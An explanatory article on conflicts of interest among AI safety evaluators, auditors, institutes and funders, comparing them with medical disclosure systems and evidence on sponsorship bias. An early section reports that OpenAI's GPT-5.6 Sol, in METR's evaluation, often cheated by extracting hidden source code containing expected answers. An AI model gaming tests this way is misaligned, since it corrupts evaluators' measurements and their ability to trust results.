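# Conflicts of interest among AI safety researchers, evaluators and auditors: disclosure rules and their limits

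## What is a conflict of interest, and who has one in AI safety?

People who judge whether an AI system is safe often have ties to the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, charged no fee when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). But it relied on access that OpenAI granted under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up before METR could post it.

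The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. This standard definition goes back to *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. The US Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, reworked it in 2009.

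The primary interest is what a professional judgement is meant to serve. For a doctor it might be the patient's welfare, and for METR it is an accurate assessment of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do and how dangerous it is. A secondary interest is anything else the person or organisation stands to gain or lose. METR gets free use of models, access to non-public material and, if it stays on good terms with the developer, probably a chance to test the next model. None of this is improper. The National Academies describe most secondary interests as legitimate, even desirable, and object only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

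The risk of undue influence on the same evaluator can differ from one evaluation to the next. On its *Featured Research* page, METR labels its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol "Partnership" and its evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement". DeepSeek had given METR no special access, so the prospect of losing it could not influence those evaluations.

Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, and the National Academies both judge severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long and close, and when the professional has a lot of discretion over the result. The harm is greater when the primary interest matters more, when the decision affects more people, and when nobody independent can check it.

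The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation involved a lot of discretion. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. An evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI, or to alarm the public, could have reported only the figure that served that aim. METR published all three and called none of them robust, which makes this kind of bias much harder.

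Accountability looks weaker. METR concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. If any of those scores were not public, outsiders could not fully check the reasoning.

### Conflict, bias and disagreement

A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest affects a judgement or result. Bias is a systematic distortion of a judgement or result, and the person responsible may not notice it. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, takeaways or tone. If so, that is evidence against one kind of bias, but the conflict remains because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR itself pointed this out and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal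 oversight.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected some judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. That need is a secondary interest. Whether its influence was undue is a separate question, and METR stands by its conclusions.

If a gift or the prospect of stock options actually distorts a professional's judgement, Thompson treats this as a separate offence from having a conflict of interest. It may involve negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. Establishing it would require an inquiry into what a particular person did and why, which conflict-of-interest rules exist partly to avoid. Thompson argues that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that trying to do so would be intrusive, and that professionals do not always know their own. He therefore thinks people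 miss the point when they respond to these rules, as they often do, by saying that money would never sway them.

A better reply is that people should judge a researcher's work, not their finances. Thompson answers that many people who depend on a judgement cannot assess it, and that those who can may only manage it after the damage has happened. How well this applies to AI probably depends on the work. If a researcher publishes a benchmark with all its code and data, critics can rerun it, and the researcher's finances matter less. But outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model that only the developer and one evaluator have seen.

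Thompson and the National Academies also advise against distinguishing "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, because this implies that no real conflict exists until somebody gives in to temptation. Policies still make this distinction. For example, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded a lot of AI safety work, defined a conflict of interest as "an actual or perceived conflict" between private interests and official responsibilities.

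People can disagree without having a conflict of interest. Two evaluators with no ties to OpenAI could easily differ over how to score a cheating attempt. A choice can also be hard without involving a secondary interest. The National Academies use the term "conflict of obligation" for a clash between two duties, as when a doctor must keep a contagious patient's confidence but also protect the people around that patient. An evaluator's promise of confidentiality could similarly clash with a duty to warn the public. Such cases are hard for outsiders to assess because the duty to keep a promise and the wish to keep the developer's goodwill could each lead an evaluator to stay silent.

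### Which interests count?

Money is the most familiar secondary interest, but the National Academies also list professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Rules focus on money because institutions can measure and compare it, not because it corrupts people more than other interests do.

It also matters who receives the benefit. *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) Clinical Guidelines Programme* describes the categories NICE applies to people who help write its guidelines. A "personal pecuniary interest" is a payment to the individual within the past 12 months. A "non-personal" one is a payment or other benefit to a department or organisation that the individual manages. A consulting fee from OpenAI to a tester would be personal, whereas METR's free model use is closer to the non-personal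 kind. The National Academies worry more about payments that raise an individual's income than about payments that support an institution. That seems right for a large university, but the difference is probably smaller at a small evaluator, where losing a developer's cooperation could put everyone's work at risk.

Another NICE category, the "personal non-pecuniary interest", is much more contentious. It can include a clear public opinion on the matter under review, if others could reasonably think the opinion prejudices the person's reading of the evidence. By that standard, a large part of the AI safety field might have a conflict, since many of its researchers have said publicly how dangerous they expect advanced AI to be.

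Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that beliefs and intellectual commitments should not count. They begin with a Scottish tobacco case from 2005, in which the judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy think this gets things backwards, and they offer some rules of thumb for telling a conflict from a mere interest:

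- It is possible, at least in theory, to eliminate a conflict. A researcher can sell shares but cannot shed a scientific training.
- A conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Industry sponsorship tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist in search of fame can find it on either side of a debate.
- A conflict can reach well beyond one person, as when an industry funds a whole body of research.

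They consider personal relationships a conflict of interest, although the effects rarely spread far. They also worry about who loses out when institutions treat opinions as conflicts. They cite an analysis of experts excluded from US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the excluded experts supported the drug or device.

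On the other side, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, argue that non-financial interests can strongly influence behaviour and are often entangled with financial ones. *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse treatments for reasons of conscience, suggests that moral convictions may be a stronger source of conflict than money, because professionals want to preserve their moral integrity and be recognised by people who share their convictions.

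Wiersma and colleagues also doubt that anyone can rank interests as primary and secondary in advance. A doctor doing routine work may rightly leave it to comfort their own distressed child. This objection partly applies to AI evaluators, because access is not purely a secondary interest. An evaluator that loses access can no longer make certain assessments, so protecting its relationship with the developer partly serves future accuracy. But that hardly justifies biasing the present assessment, and the distinction between primary and secondary interests still seems usable here.

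Bero and Grundy's tests give a mixed result for beliefs about AI. A researcher cannot sell a conviction that AI will cause a catastrophe. But once the researcher has stated it, the direction of any bias is fairly easy to guess, and a funder who shares the conviction can spread its influence well beyond one person. The most defensible distinction seems to be between holding an opinion and having something at stake in it. A researcher who merely thinks advanced AI is dangerous has a point of view, but a researcher also has a secondary interest if a reassuring result would hurt their grants, friendships or political campaign, or if an alarming result would hurt their standing at a developer. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because excluding everyone with an opinion would exclude most of the experts. For opinions, Bero and Grundy recommend written position statements and panels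 with deliberately contrasting views.

### Disclosure, management and prohibition

Thompson describes three responses to a conflict and thinks more severe conflicts call for more rigorous responses. The mildest is disclosure, which means declaring the interest to readers, an institution or a public register. He thinks people should disclose whatever those affected should want to know to judge how severe the conflict is. METR's note about OpenAI's right of approval is one such disclosure. It lets readers discount the evaluation, but they can't do anything about the approval right. Thompson thinks disclosure is usually insufficient for roughly this reason.

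Management means taking steps to reduce the conflict's effect, such as selling shares, putting them in a blind trust, or accepting independent oversight. Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular assessment or decision, is also a form of management, though it comes closer to prohibition as it covers more of someone's job. Open Philanthropy had its grant investigators list relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Its legal team then decided whether each conflict required telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or full recusal. Thompson warns that management becomes permission unless somebody independent keeps watching.

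A prohibition bans the activity or the interest, either entirely or in part. METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and Open Philanthropy barred its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. In Thompson's example of a partial prohibition, a researcher with a patent on a drug might be barred from leading the trial but still allowed to advise on dosage. Even the strictest rule depends on some disclosure, because an institution has to know about an interest to forbid it.

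### Who has which interest?

The table gives the typical case for each group. Some people belong to more than one.

| Who | What they judge | Typical secondary interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' employees | Their own company's models and safeguards | Salary, shares, promotion, colleagues' goodwill |
| Outside evaluators | A developer's models or safety claims | Access, free model use, sometimes fees |
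| Auditors | A developer's conduct or claims, against a stated standard | Fees and repeat business |
| Government institutes | Models, often before release | Continued access, their government's policy aims |
| Academics with industry funding | Methods, benchmarks, broader claims about risk | Grants, computing power, future jobs |
| Philanthropic funders | Which research and advocacy to support | Investments, friends among grantees, a cause |
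| Commentators and officials with investments | Companies, and the rules for them | The value of their holdings |

Employees probably have the most severe conflicts by Thompson's criteria, because so much of their income and career can depend on one company. They may also be the only people with the knowledge or access to do certain work, and Thompson acknowledges that it is sometimes necessary to accept a conflict for that reason.

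Outside evaluators disagree about whether to accept fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger and better-established industries, whereas METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Refusing fees removes one secondary interest, but evaluators still need access from developers.

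Evaluators are not necessarily auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as pilots of "informal" procedures, at a time when it had no formal arrangements for third-party evaluation. An auditor reports whether a company meets a stated standard, and that company often pays for the audit. Accountants have long had this problem, and the National Academies note that the profession's failure to follow its own conflict-of-interest codes led to more government regulation.

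Government institutes have no shareholders, but they too may need a developer's cooperation. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. An institute that wants more time with the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

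*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found company names in the acknowledgements of roughly 15–20% of purely academic papers from three major machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Companies may be acknowledged for reasons other than funding, so this is only a rough guide to how many of these papers had industry funding.

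Philanthropic funders decide which evaluators and critics can afford to work, and their staff often know the applicants. Open Philanthropy said many of its team had close personal ties to the communities it funded, and it asked grant investigators to declare any romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors connected to their grants.

Commentators and officials who don't work with an AI developer may still own part of one. The size and directness of the holding matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy's rules on personal investments covered individual stocks and even bets on PredictIt, a prediction market, but not index funds, through which millions of people own small stakes in AI companies.

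## How do disclosure rules work in medicine and research?

Medical journals, funding agencies and drug regulators all require some people to declare their interests, but they differ in who reports and who decides what to do about it. Authors report their own interests on a journal's disclosure form, and readers decide what to make of them. Researchers with US federal health funding also report their own interests, but an official at their university must then decide whether each interest is a conflict and how to handle it. Under Open Payments, a public register in the US, drug and device companies report what they paid, so a payment can be checked against the recipient's own disclosure.

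In 2008 Senator Charles Grassley's staff asked drug companies what they had paid Charles Nemeroff, then chair of psychiatry at Emory University, and compared the answers with what he had told Emory. By their count, the companies had paid him about $2.8 million between 2000 and 2007, and he had failed to declare at least $1.2 million of it. Emory had relied largely on his word. Nemeroff said he had followed the university's rules to the best of his knowledge. In 2010 Congress created Open Payments, which Grassley and a colleague had proposed, and in 2011 the government tightened its rule for federally funded researchers.

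### The journal editors' form

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) introduced a standard disclosure form in 2009 because journals had been asking authors different questions. Its member journals, which include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, require authors to use the form. In *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, ICMJE encourages other journals to require it too.

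The current ICMJE disclosure form, *Disclosure of Interest* (2021), has thirteen items. The *ICMJE Disclosure Form* that Tsiachristas (2022) completed for a report on a heart-risk test gives their full wording. Item 1 covers all support for the manuscript since planning of the work began, including study materials and help with writing. The other items go back 36 months and cover grants, royalties, consulting and lecture fees, expert testimony, travel, patents, advisory boards, shares, and gifts or services in kind. They also cover leadership roles in other organisations, including unpaid roles in advocacy groups. Item 13 covers any other financial or non-financial interest.

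There is no minimum amount for disclosure. Authors only have to list ties to organisations whose interests the manuscript might affect, but they should interpret this broadly. For example, someone writing about the epidemiology of high blood pressure should declare ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the manuscript never mentions the drugs. Authors who are unsure should list the tie.

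But the form has no column for amounts. An author who received $500 for consulting and one who received $500,000 can give the same answer, so readers can't easily tell how severe the conflict is.

The author sends the disclosure form to the journal, which should publish it or a statement based on it. The journal should also publish the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data and writing the report, and whether the authors had access to the data. ICMJE (2026) strengthened the guidance on access. All authors should now be able to review the data behind the results, and when academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data. This seems more useful than requiring more disclosure, because an academic with access might be able to tell whether the sponsor left anything out, which a reader can't tell just from learning that the sponsor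 held all the data.

Guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) does not require journals to check disclosure forms against any outside record. The committee never sees the forms itself (ICMJE, *Disclosure Forms*). ICMJE treats deliberate omission as misconduct, but its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) acknowledges that the committee has no authority to monitor or enforce how non-member journals use its guidance.

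An author who declares a tie can usually still publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is stricter with peer reviewers, who should recuse themselves if there is potential for bias, and with editors, who should stay out of decisions on papers where they have a potential conflict. This may be partly because readers can examine an author's argument but rarely see why a journal accepted or rejected the paper.

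The 2009 version of the ICMJE disclosure form required authors to declare their own financial ties and similar ones held by their spouses and children under 18, according to *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*. It also had a section on non-financial ties. The committee removed the family requirement and the non-financial section the next year after largely negative feedback. In ICMJE's *Toward More Uniform Conflict Disclosures* (2010), the editors explained that commenters saw "immense difficulty" in defining interests beyond direct payments to authors or their institutions. The editors still believed that indirect and non-financial interests could influence research, so they added an open-ended question about anything else that readers might see as an influence. They described this as less intrusive, and admitted that it leaves authors to decide what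 to disclose. An author who sees nothing odd about a spouse's job at the sponsor might therefore leave it out in good faith.

### The New England Journal's ban on conflicted editorials

The *New England Journal of Medicine* began asking authors about their financial ties in 1984. In 1990 it went beyond disclosure and, for a while, barred people with a financial interest in a company from writing editorials or review articles about that company's products or a competitor's. The journal reasoned that such articles consist mainly of selecting and interpreting other people's evidence. In Thompson's terms, the author has a lot of discretion, and readers have no new data to help them check how the author used it.

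The ban proved hard to apply. In 2000 the journal's editors acknowledged that nearly half of the drug reviews it had published since 1997 had authors with ties that the policy forbade. Two years later Jeffrey Drazen and Gregory Curfman, who then ran the journal, limited the ban to "significant" interests, so that payments of up to $10,000 a year from a company would generally no longer disqualify an author. They explained that in the previous two years they had managed to commission and publish only one review of a new kind of drug treatment.

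That is a real problem, since doctors need reviews of new drugs, but it is less clear that the journal had run out of alternatives. A specialist who helped develop a drug knows things that others don't, but a statistician or a doctor from a neighbouring field can often judge whether a trial was any good. Still, a ban clearly does more harm when most of the experts have ties to the companies, and the same could easily be true of AI evaluation.

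### The US Public Health Service rule

In 1995, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued *Objectivity in Research*, a rule meant to keep researchers' financial interests from biasing work funded by the Public Health Service. The Service includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. The current version of the rule, 42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F, applies to everyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the funded research, whatever their job title, which can include outside consultants.

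These researchers must declare a "significant financial interest" that reasonably appears related to their work for the institution. The threshold depends on the type of interest:

- For a listed company, it is more than $5,000 in total, adding payments over the past 12 months to the current value of any shares.
- For an unlisted company, it is more than $5,000 in payments over the past 12 months, or any shares at all.
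- Patents and other intellectual property count once they produce income.

The interests of spouses and dependent children count too. Researchers must report travel that somebody else paid for, unless the payer was a government body, a university or a similar institution. They don't have to declare their university salary, or income from mutual funds and retirement accounts whose investments they don't control. The thresholds used to be looser. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a family could hold shares worth up to $10,000 without declaring them.

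Researchers first declare their interests by the time they apply for funding. They update the declaration at least once a year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest.

An official at the institution first decides whether each declared interest is related to the research, meaning that the research could affect the interest or the company concerned. If it is related, the official decides whether it could "directly and significantly affect" the design, conduct or reporting of the research. An interest that meets both tests counts as a financial conflict of interest. This definition is narrower than the National Academies', under which a risk of undue influence is enough, and it gives the official a lot of discretion.

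If there is a conflict, the institution must adopt a management plan before it spends any of the grant. The plan might require the researcher to disclose the conflict in publications, sell shares or give up part of the project. It might also call for an independent monitor with the power to protect the research from bias. The institution reports the conflict to the funding agency, with its approximate value and the institution's reasons for expecting the plan to work. It must then monitor compliance until the project ends.

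The public sees much less, because the institution has to disclose only the interests of senior and key personnel that it has judged to be conflicts. It must post this information on a website or send it within five business days to anyone who asks. If an official decides that a $50,000 consulting fee is unrelated to the research, outsiders may never hear of it, though the health department can still inspect the records.

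Conflict-of-interest rules are usually designed to avoid inquiries into actual bias, but this rule requires one when the normal process has failed. If a researcher failed to declare a conflict in time, or the institution failed to manage it, the institution has 120 days from finding this out to review whether the research was biased. If it finds bias, it must tell the funding agency what damage the bias did and what it will do about it. The agency can suspend funding. In a clinical trial of a treatment's safety or effectiveness, the researcher must also disclose the conflict in every public presentation of the results and request an addendum to earlier presentations.

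The rule's main weakness is probably that the institution judging a researcher's conflicts also wants the grant. The rule covers individual researchers' interests but doesn't require institutions to declare or manage their own shareholdings. Institutional shareholdings became a prominent issue after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The director of the institute running the trial had founded a biotechnology company that helped to fund the institute, and he and the university both held shares in it. A university committee had reviewed the arrangement years earlier. This doesn't prove that money influenced how the researchers ran the trial, but a university that owns shares in a company is poorly placed to decide whether a researcher's shares in the same company are a problem.

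### Open Payments

Open Payments requires makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies to report every year what they gave to physicians, some other clinicians (such as nurse practitioners) and teaching hospitals. They report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, which publishes the records by 30 June of the following year in a database that anyone can search by name.

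The reporting thresholds are low. For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* puts them at $13.82 for a single payment or gift, and companies must report even smaller ones once the recipient's total for the year passes $138.13. The records give the amount and type of each payment and name any related drug or device. They also include payments made through an intermediary, such as a medical society, and payments that the recipient asked the company to send to someone else.

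For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* counts 17.07 million records from 1,833 companies, covering about 668,000 physicians. The records total $14.67 billion, almost two thirds of it in research payments. CMS doesn't decide whether any of these payments creates a conflict, so a journal editor, university or patient has to look up the records and make that judgement.

Recipients can review their records before publication and dispute mistakes, but CMS doesn't require them to. Companies must keep the underlying documents for at least five years after publication. Fines for late, inaccurate or incomplete reporting start at $1,000, according to eCFR's *Penalties for failure to report*, and can reach $1 million, according to CMS's *Audits and Penalties*. Both figures are subject to annual adjustment. Because companies do the reporting, a doctor can't keep a payment out of the register by forgetting or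 choosing not to disclose it.

However, the register has large gaps. Companies don't report payments to their own employees, because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes them from the list of recipients. The list also leaves out people who work on trials but aren't clinicians, such as statisticians. The ownership records cover physicians' immediate families, but shares in listed companies and mutual funds are exempt, so these records mostly concern private companies. Companies can also ask CMS to delay publishing some payments related to research and development, and can renew the request for up to four calendar years after the payment, so a paper about a new drug could come out well before the payments behind it are published.

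Cross-checking therefore works only for some interests. If an author declares nothing but the register lists $30,000 in consulting fees from the relevant company, the editor has good reason to ask questions. But an author with no entries in the register could still own a lot of the company's shares. The next section covers how often declarations and the register disagree.

### Limits on guideline panels and drug committees

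People who write treatment guidelines or advise a regulator on whether to approve a drug can affect far more patients than someone who writes a typical paper. So the rules for these roles are more likely to exclude people with conflicts of interest or restrict what they can do.

In its 2011 standards for clinical guidelines, the Institute of Medicine recommended that candidates for a guideline panel declare their interests in writing to the people choosing its members. Where possible, panels should have no members with conflicts. Otherwise, those members should be a minority and none should chair. Members should also sell investments that they or their families hold in affected companies. The standards have no legal force, so their effect depends on the medical society or agency that convenes the panel. NICE's categories, described in the previous section, serve a similar purpose in the UK.

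Outside experts on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees usually count as temporary government employees, which makes them subject to a criminal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208. The law bars them from taking part in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or any organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Members give the FDA a confidential financial report, and its staff check this against the products and companies on the agenda.

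Some interests do not exclude a member. Regulations under the statute have exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in total in listed companies. The FDA can also grant a waiver, which it publishes before the meeting, if it decides that its need for the person's expertise outweighs the conflict. A separate ethics rule covers ties that are not current financial interests but might look bad, such as having consulted for the company within the past year. In those cases the agency decides whether the person can take part.

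Excluding people on the wrong grounds can also bias a committee. Bero and Grundy give the example of FDA experts who were excluded for their opinions. This is one reason to limit exclusion mainly to financial and family ties, as the statute largely does.

### One investigator under all four systems

Suppose a cardiologist at a US university leads a trial of a new drug. The NIH and the drug's manufacturer, a listed company, share the cost. In the past year the manufacturer paid her $4,000 for consulting. She owns $3,000 of its shares, and her husband earns $120,000 a year working there. She later publishes the results, and the FDA considers her for a committee that will advise on the drug.

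| Interest | ICMJE form | Public Health Service rule | Open Payments | FDA committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 consulting fee | Declared, without the amount | Declared, because fee and shares together exceed $5,000 | Reported by the company, with the amount | Agency decides whether it looks bad enough to exclude her |
| $3,000 in listed shares | Declared, without the amount | Declared, for the same reason | Missed | Probably exempt |
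| Husband's job | Only if she thinks of it under item 13 | Declared | Missed | Could bar her without a waiver |

Her husband's job is worth far more to the household than the consulting fee and the shares combined, yet two of the four systems could omit it. A reader who checked both her published form and Open Payments might find only the fee and the shares, and conclude that her ties to the company were minor.

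The Public Health Service rule works best here. It covers all three interests, and the university official would very likely find a conflict, since the trial could affect the company's value and her husband's job. The official might then require her to sell the shares and put someone independent in charge of analysing the data. But the rule applies only because the NIH funds part of the trial. If the manufacturer paid for all of it, a separate FDA rule would still require the company to collect some of the same information, but with much higher thresholds.

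A researcher whose husband works for the manufacturer probably could not serve on the FDA committee. If the committee's advice could affect his pay or job, she would need a waiver. Even if it couldn't, the ethics rule covers companies that employ a member's spouse. Her university's contract with the manufacturer could also exclude her, because the statute counts an employer's interests. She might be able to serve on a guideline panel that followed the Institute of Medicine's standards, but she could not chair it.

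Small changes to the facts would alter these results considerably. If the company had paid the consulting fee 18 months ago, the ICMJE form would still cover it, but the Public Health Service rule would not. Her shares alone would fall below the $5,000 threshold, so without her husband's interests she would have nothing to declare to the university. If the company were unlisted, Open Payments would include her shares and any that her husband owned, but still not his salary.

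If she worked for the manufacturer, Open Payments would leave out her salary. If the company also held the federal grant, the Public Health Service rule would exempt her salary and shares, because it excludes pay from the funded institution and ownership in it. Readers would learn about her job mainly from the affiliation on her paper. Both systems were designed for outsiders who take money from a company, so they would not cover the largest financial interest of an AI developer's own safety researchers.

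## Does disclosure reduce bias or help readers allow for it?

Disclosure rules can only help if people follow them and somebody acts differently as a result. A reader might discount a result, for example, or a researcher might turn down a fee to avoid declaring it. Disclosure could also backfire if researchers who have declared a tie feel freer to favour the company. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where thousands of trials are similar enough to compare, and from laboratory games in which one person advises another.

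### Do interests predict results?

On average, company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices report more favourable results than studies with other funders. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared the two groups. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely (1.19 to 1.51) to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

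The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could conclude almost nothing about whether sponsors play down harms, because only four papers had studied this and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. This gap makes the review harder to apply to AI, since a safety evaluation is mostly a search for harms.

Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers), so some of the favourable slant probably came from how researchers described their results. A company might also test its drug against a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a standard checklist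 of methods could miss both.

Sponsored trials could also have more favourable results for an innocent reason. Trials are expensive, so companies have good reason to pay for them mainly when they already expect the drug to work. Cochrane's reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a bit stronger than their data support, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random.

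The pattern also appears in the trials doctors are most likely to hear about. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials that also had other funders (80%). Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one. Doctors may cite positive trials more often, so these percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

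Funding for a trial goes to an institution, whereas consulting fees and shares benefit the investigator personally. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate the two. They randomly sampled 195 drug trials published in leading clinical journals in 2013 and searched for ties between the drug's manufacturer and the first or last author, such as consulting fees, shares or a job. Of the 132 trials in which at least one of these authors had a tie, 103 (78%) were positive, compared with 33 of the 63 trials without a tie (52%).

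The odds ratio is 3.23, which sounds more dramatic than 78% against 52%. Odds are the number of positive trials divided by the number of negative ones, and they rise quickly once most trials are positive. When the researchers adjusted for industry funding, the odds ratio was 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7), and it hardly changed when they also adjusted for sample size, the type of comparator and several other features.

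Lundh and Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, point out in *The ties that bind* (2017) that earlier studies of investigators' ties had conflicting results, partly because investigators with ties often run company-funded trials. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the ties from the effect of the trial funding. Ahn and colleagues only partly solved this problem. For trials without industry funding, their odds ratio was 2.53 with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 15, so ties might have made a large difference in those trials or none at all.

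The results may also have caused some of the ties. Much of the search covered the two years before publication, when a company might already have seen good results and hired the investigator to give talks about them. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causation, but they cite some more direct evidence of pressure. In a 2002 survey of 3,247 NIH scientists, 15.5% admitted to changing the design, methods or results of a study because of pressure from a funder.

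### Why an average doesn't settle a single case

Of the 132 trials whose investigators had ties, 103 (78%) were positive, compared with 52% of trials without ties. Even if the ties explained the whole gap, about 69 of the 132 would have been positive without them, so the ties would account for only about 34 of the 103 positive results. A reader who blamed the ties for all 103 would be wrong about two thirds of them, and the averages don't show which third the ties produced.

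The same calculation with Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 attributes about one in five favourable company-sponsored results to sponsorship. Both figures are probably too high, since unpublished trials and companies' choice of promising drugs could explain part of the gap. But the calculation only counts results that changed from negative to positive, and a financial tie could also lead someone to exaggerate a result that would have been positive anyway.

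An average can also obscure that different funders may favour opposite conclusions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by competing industries reached unfavourable ones. Eight reviews is a small sample, but the label "industry-funded" would clearly have been useless here without the name of the industry.

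So the averages are mainly useful for deciding which papers need a closer look. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline on reporting trials, treats authors' interests as context for judging whether a trial used a relevant comparator, chose suitable patients and reported its unfavourable results. Unlike a declaration of interests, these checks can reveal a problem in a particular paper.

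### Do people declare their interests?

Most investigators with ties declare them, but omissions are too common to ignore. Ahn and colleagues found ties for 231 of 397 investigators. Of these, 197 had declared a tie in the paper and 34 (about 15%) had not, although the journal had given them the chance. Those 34 made up 17% of the 200 investigators who declared nothing. The real rates are probably higher, since the researchers searched only the first five pages of Google results, ten of each investigator's other papers and two US databases.

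Researchers can check declarations more thoroughly against Open Payments, the US register of payments to physicians. In 2018 one team looked up 100 physicians who had received the most money from makers of surgical and medical devices. These physicians had declared the conflict in only about 37% of their relevant articles. Another team checked the declarations of 344 oncologists against the register and found that about a third had not fully disclosed payments from the company that sponsored their trial.

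These figures don't establish a general rate of non-disclosure, because the first team chose people with unusually large payments and the second counted partial declarations as failures. Undisclosed conflicts were about as common in the sweetener reviews, occurring in 13 of the 31.

An omission can be honest, since authors forget payments or decide that they aren't relevant, and the register can contain mistakes. Whatever the reason, readers can't treat "nothing to declare" as proof of independence. Omissions also matter to researchers who study these ties. When Ahn and colleagues used only the ties that investigators had declared, the adjusted odds ratio was 2.94, compared with 3.57 when they included the undeclared ones. The difference could easily be chance, but studies that rely on declarations alone may well underestimate the association.

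In some fields, most authors have financial ties. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Phase III Randomized Controlled Trials*, Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte (2024) found relevant payments or shares for 528 of 656 author entries (about 80%) across 25 trials of one class of cancer drug. Disclosing every tie there wouldn't help readers choose between papers, at least not without the amounts. AI evaluation could end up in the same position.

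### Do readers and reviewers adjust?

To adjust correctly for a conflict of interest, a reader would have to discount a paper by about as much as the conflict had distorted it. Nobody knows that amount for a given paper, so most experiments test only whether readers react to a disclosure.

Readers often allow for a conflict of interest when the disclosure is hard to miss. In 2012 researchers sent 503 US internists abstracts of made-up trials of three imaginary drugs. They varied the rigour of the trial and whether the abstract named the NIH as the funder, named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, or named no funder. The 269 physicians who replied were less willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial than after an NIH-funded one (odds ratio 0.52). *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an earlier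 experiment in which *BMJ* readers received an article on treating shingles and found it less valid and believable if its authors declared that they worked for a drug company.

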